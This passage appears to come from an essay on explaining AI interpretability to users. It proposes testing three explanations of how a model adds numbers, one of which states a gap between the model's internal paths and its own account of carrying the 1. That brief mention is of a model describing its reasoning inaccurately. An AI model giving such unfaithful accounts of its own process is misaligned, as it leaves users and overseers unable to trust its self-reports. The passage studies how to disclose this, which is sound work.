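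Trust is also an incomplete measure of whether a disclosure works. A better test would give each of three groups a different explanation: "It remembers the sum", "Complex processes are involved", or a description of the two paths that also states the gap. Researchers could ask each group what would happen to the answer if someone disrupted the path for the last digit, whether the model's account of carrying the 1 is reliable, and when they would check a sum with a calculator. If the group that read about the gap did no better, the sentence about it would not be worth including for that audience.
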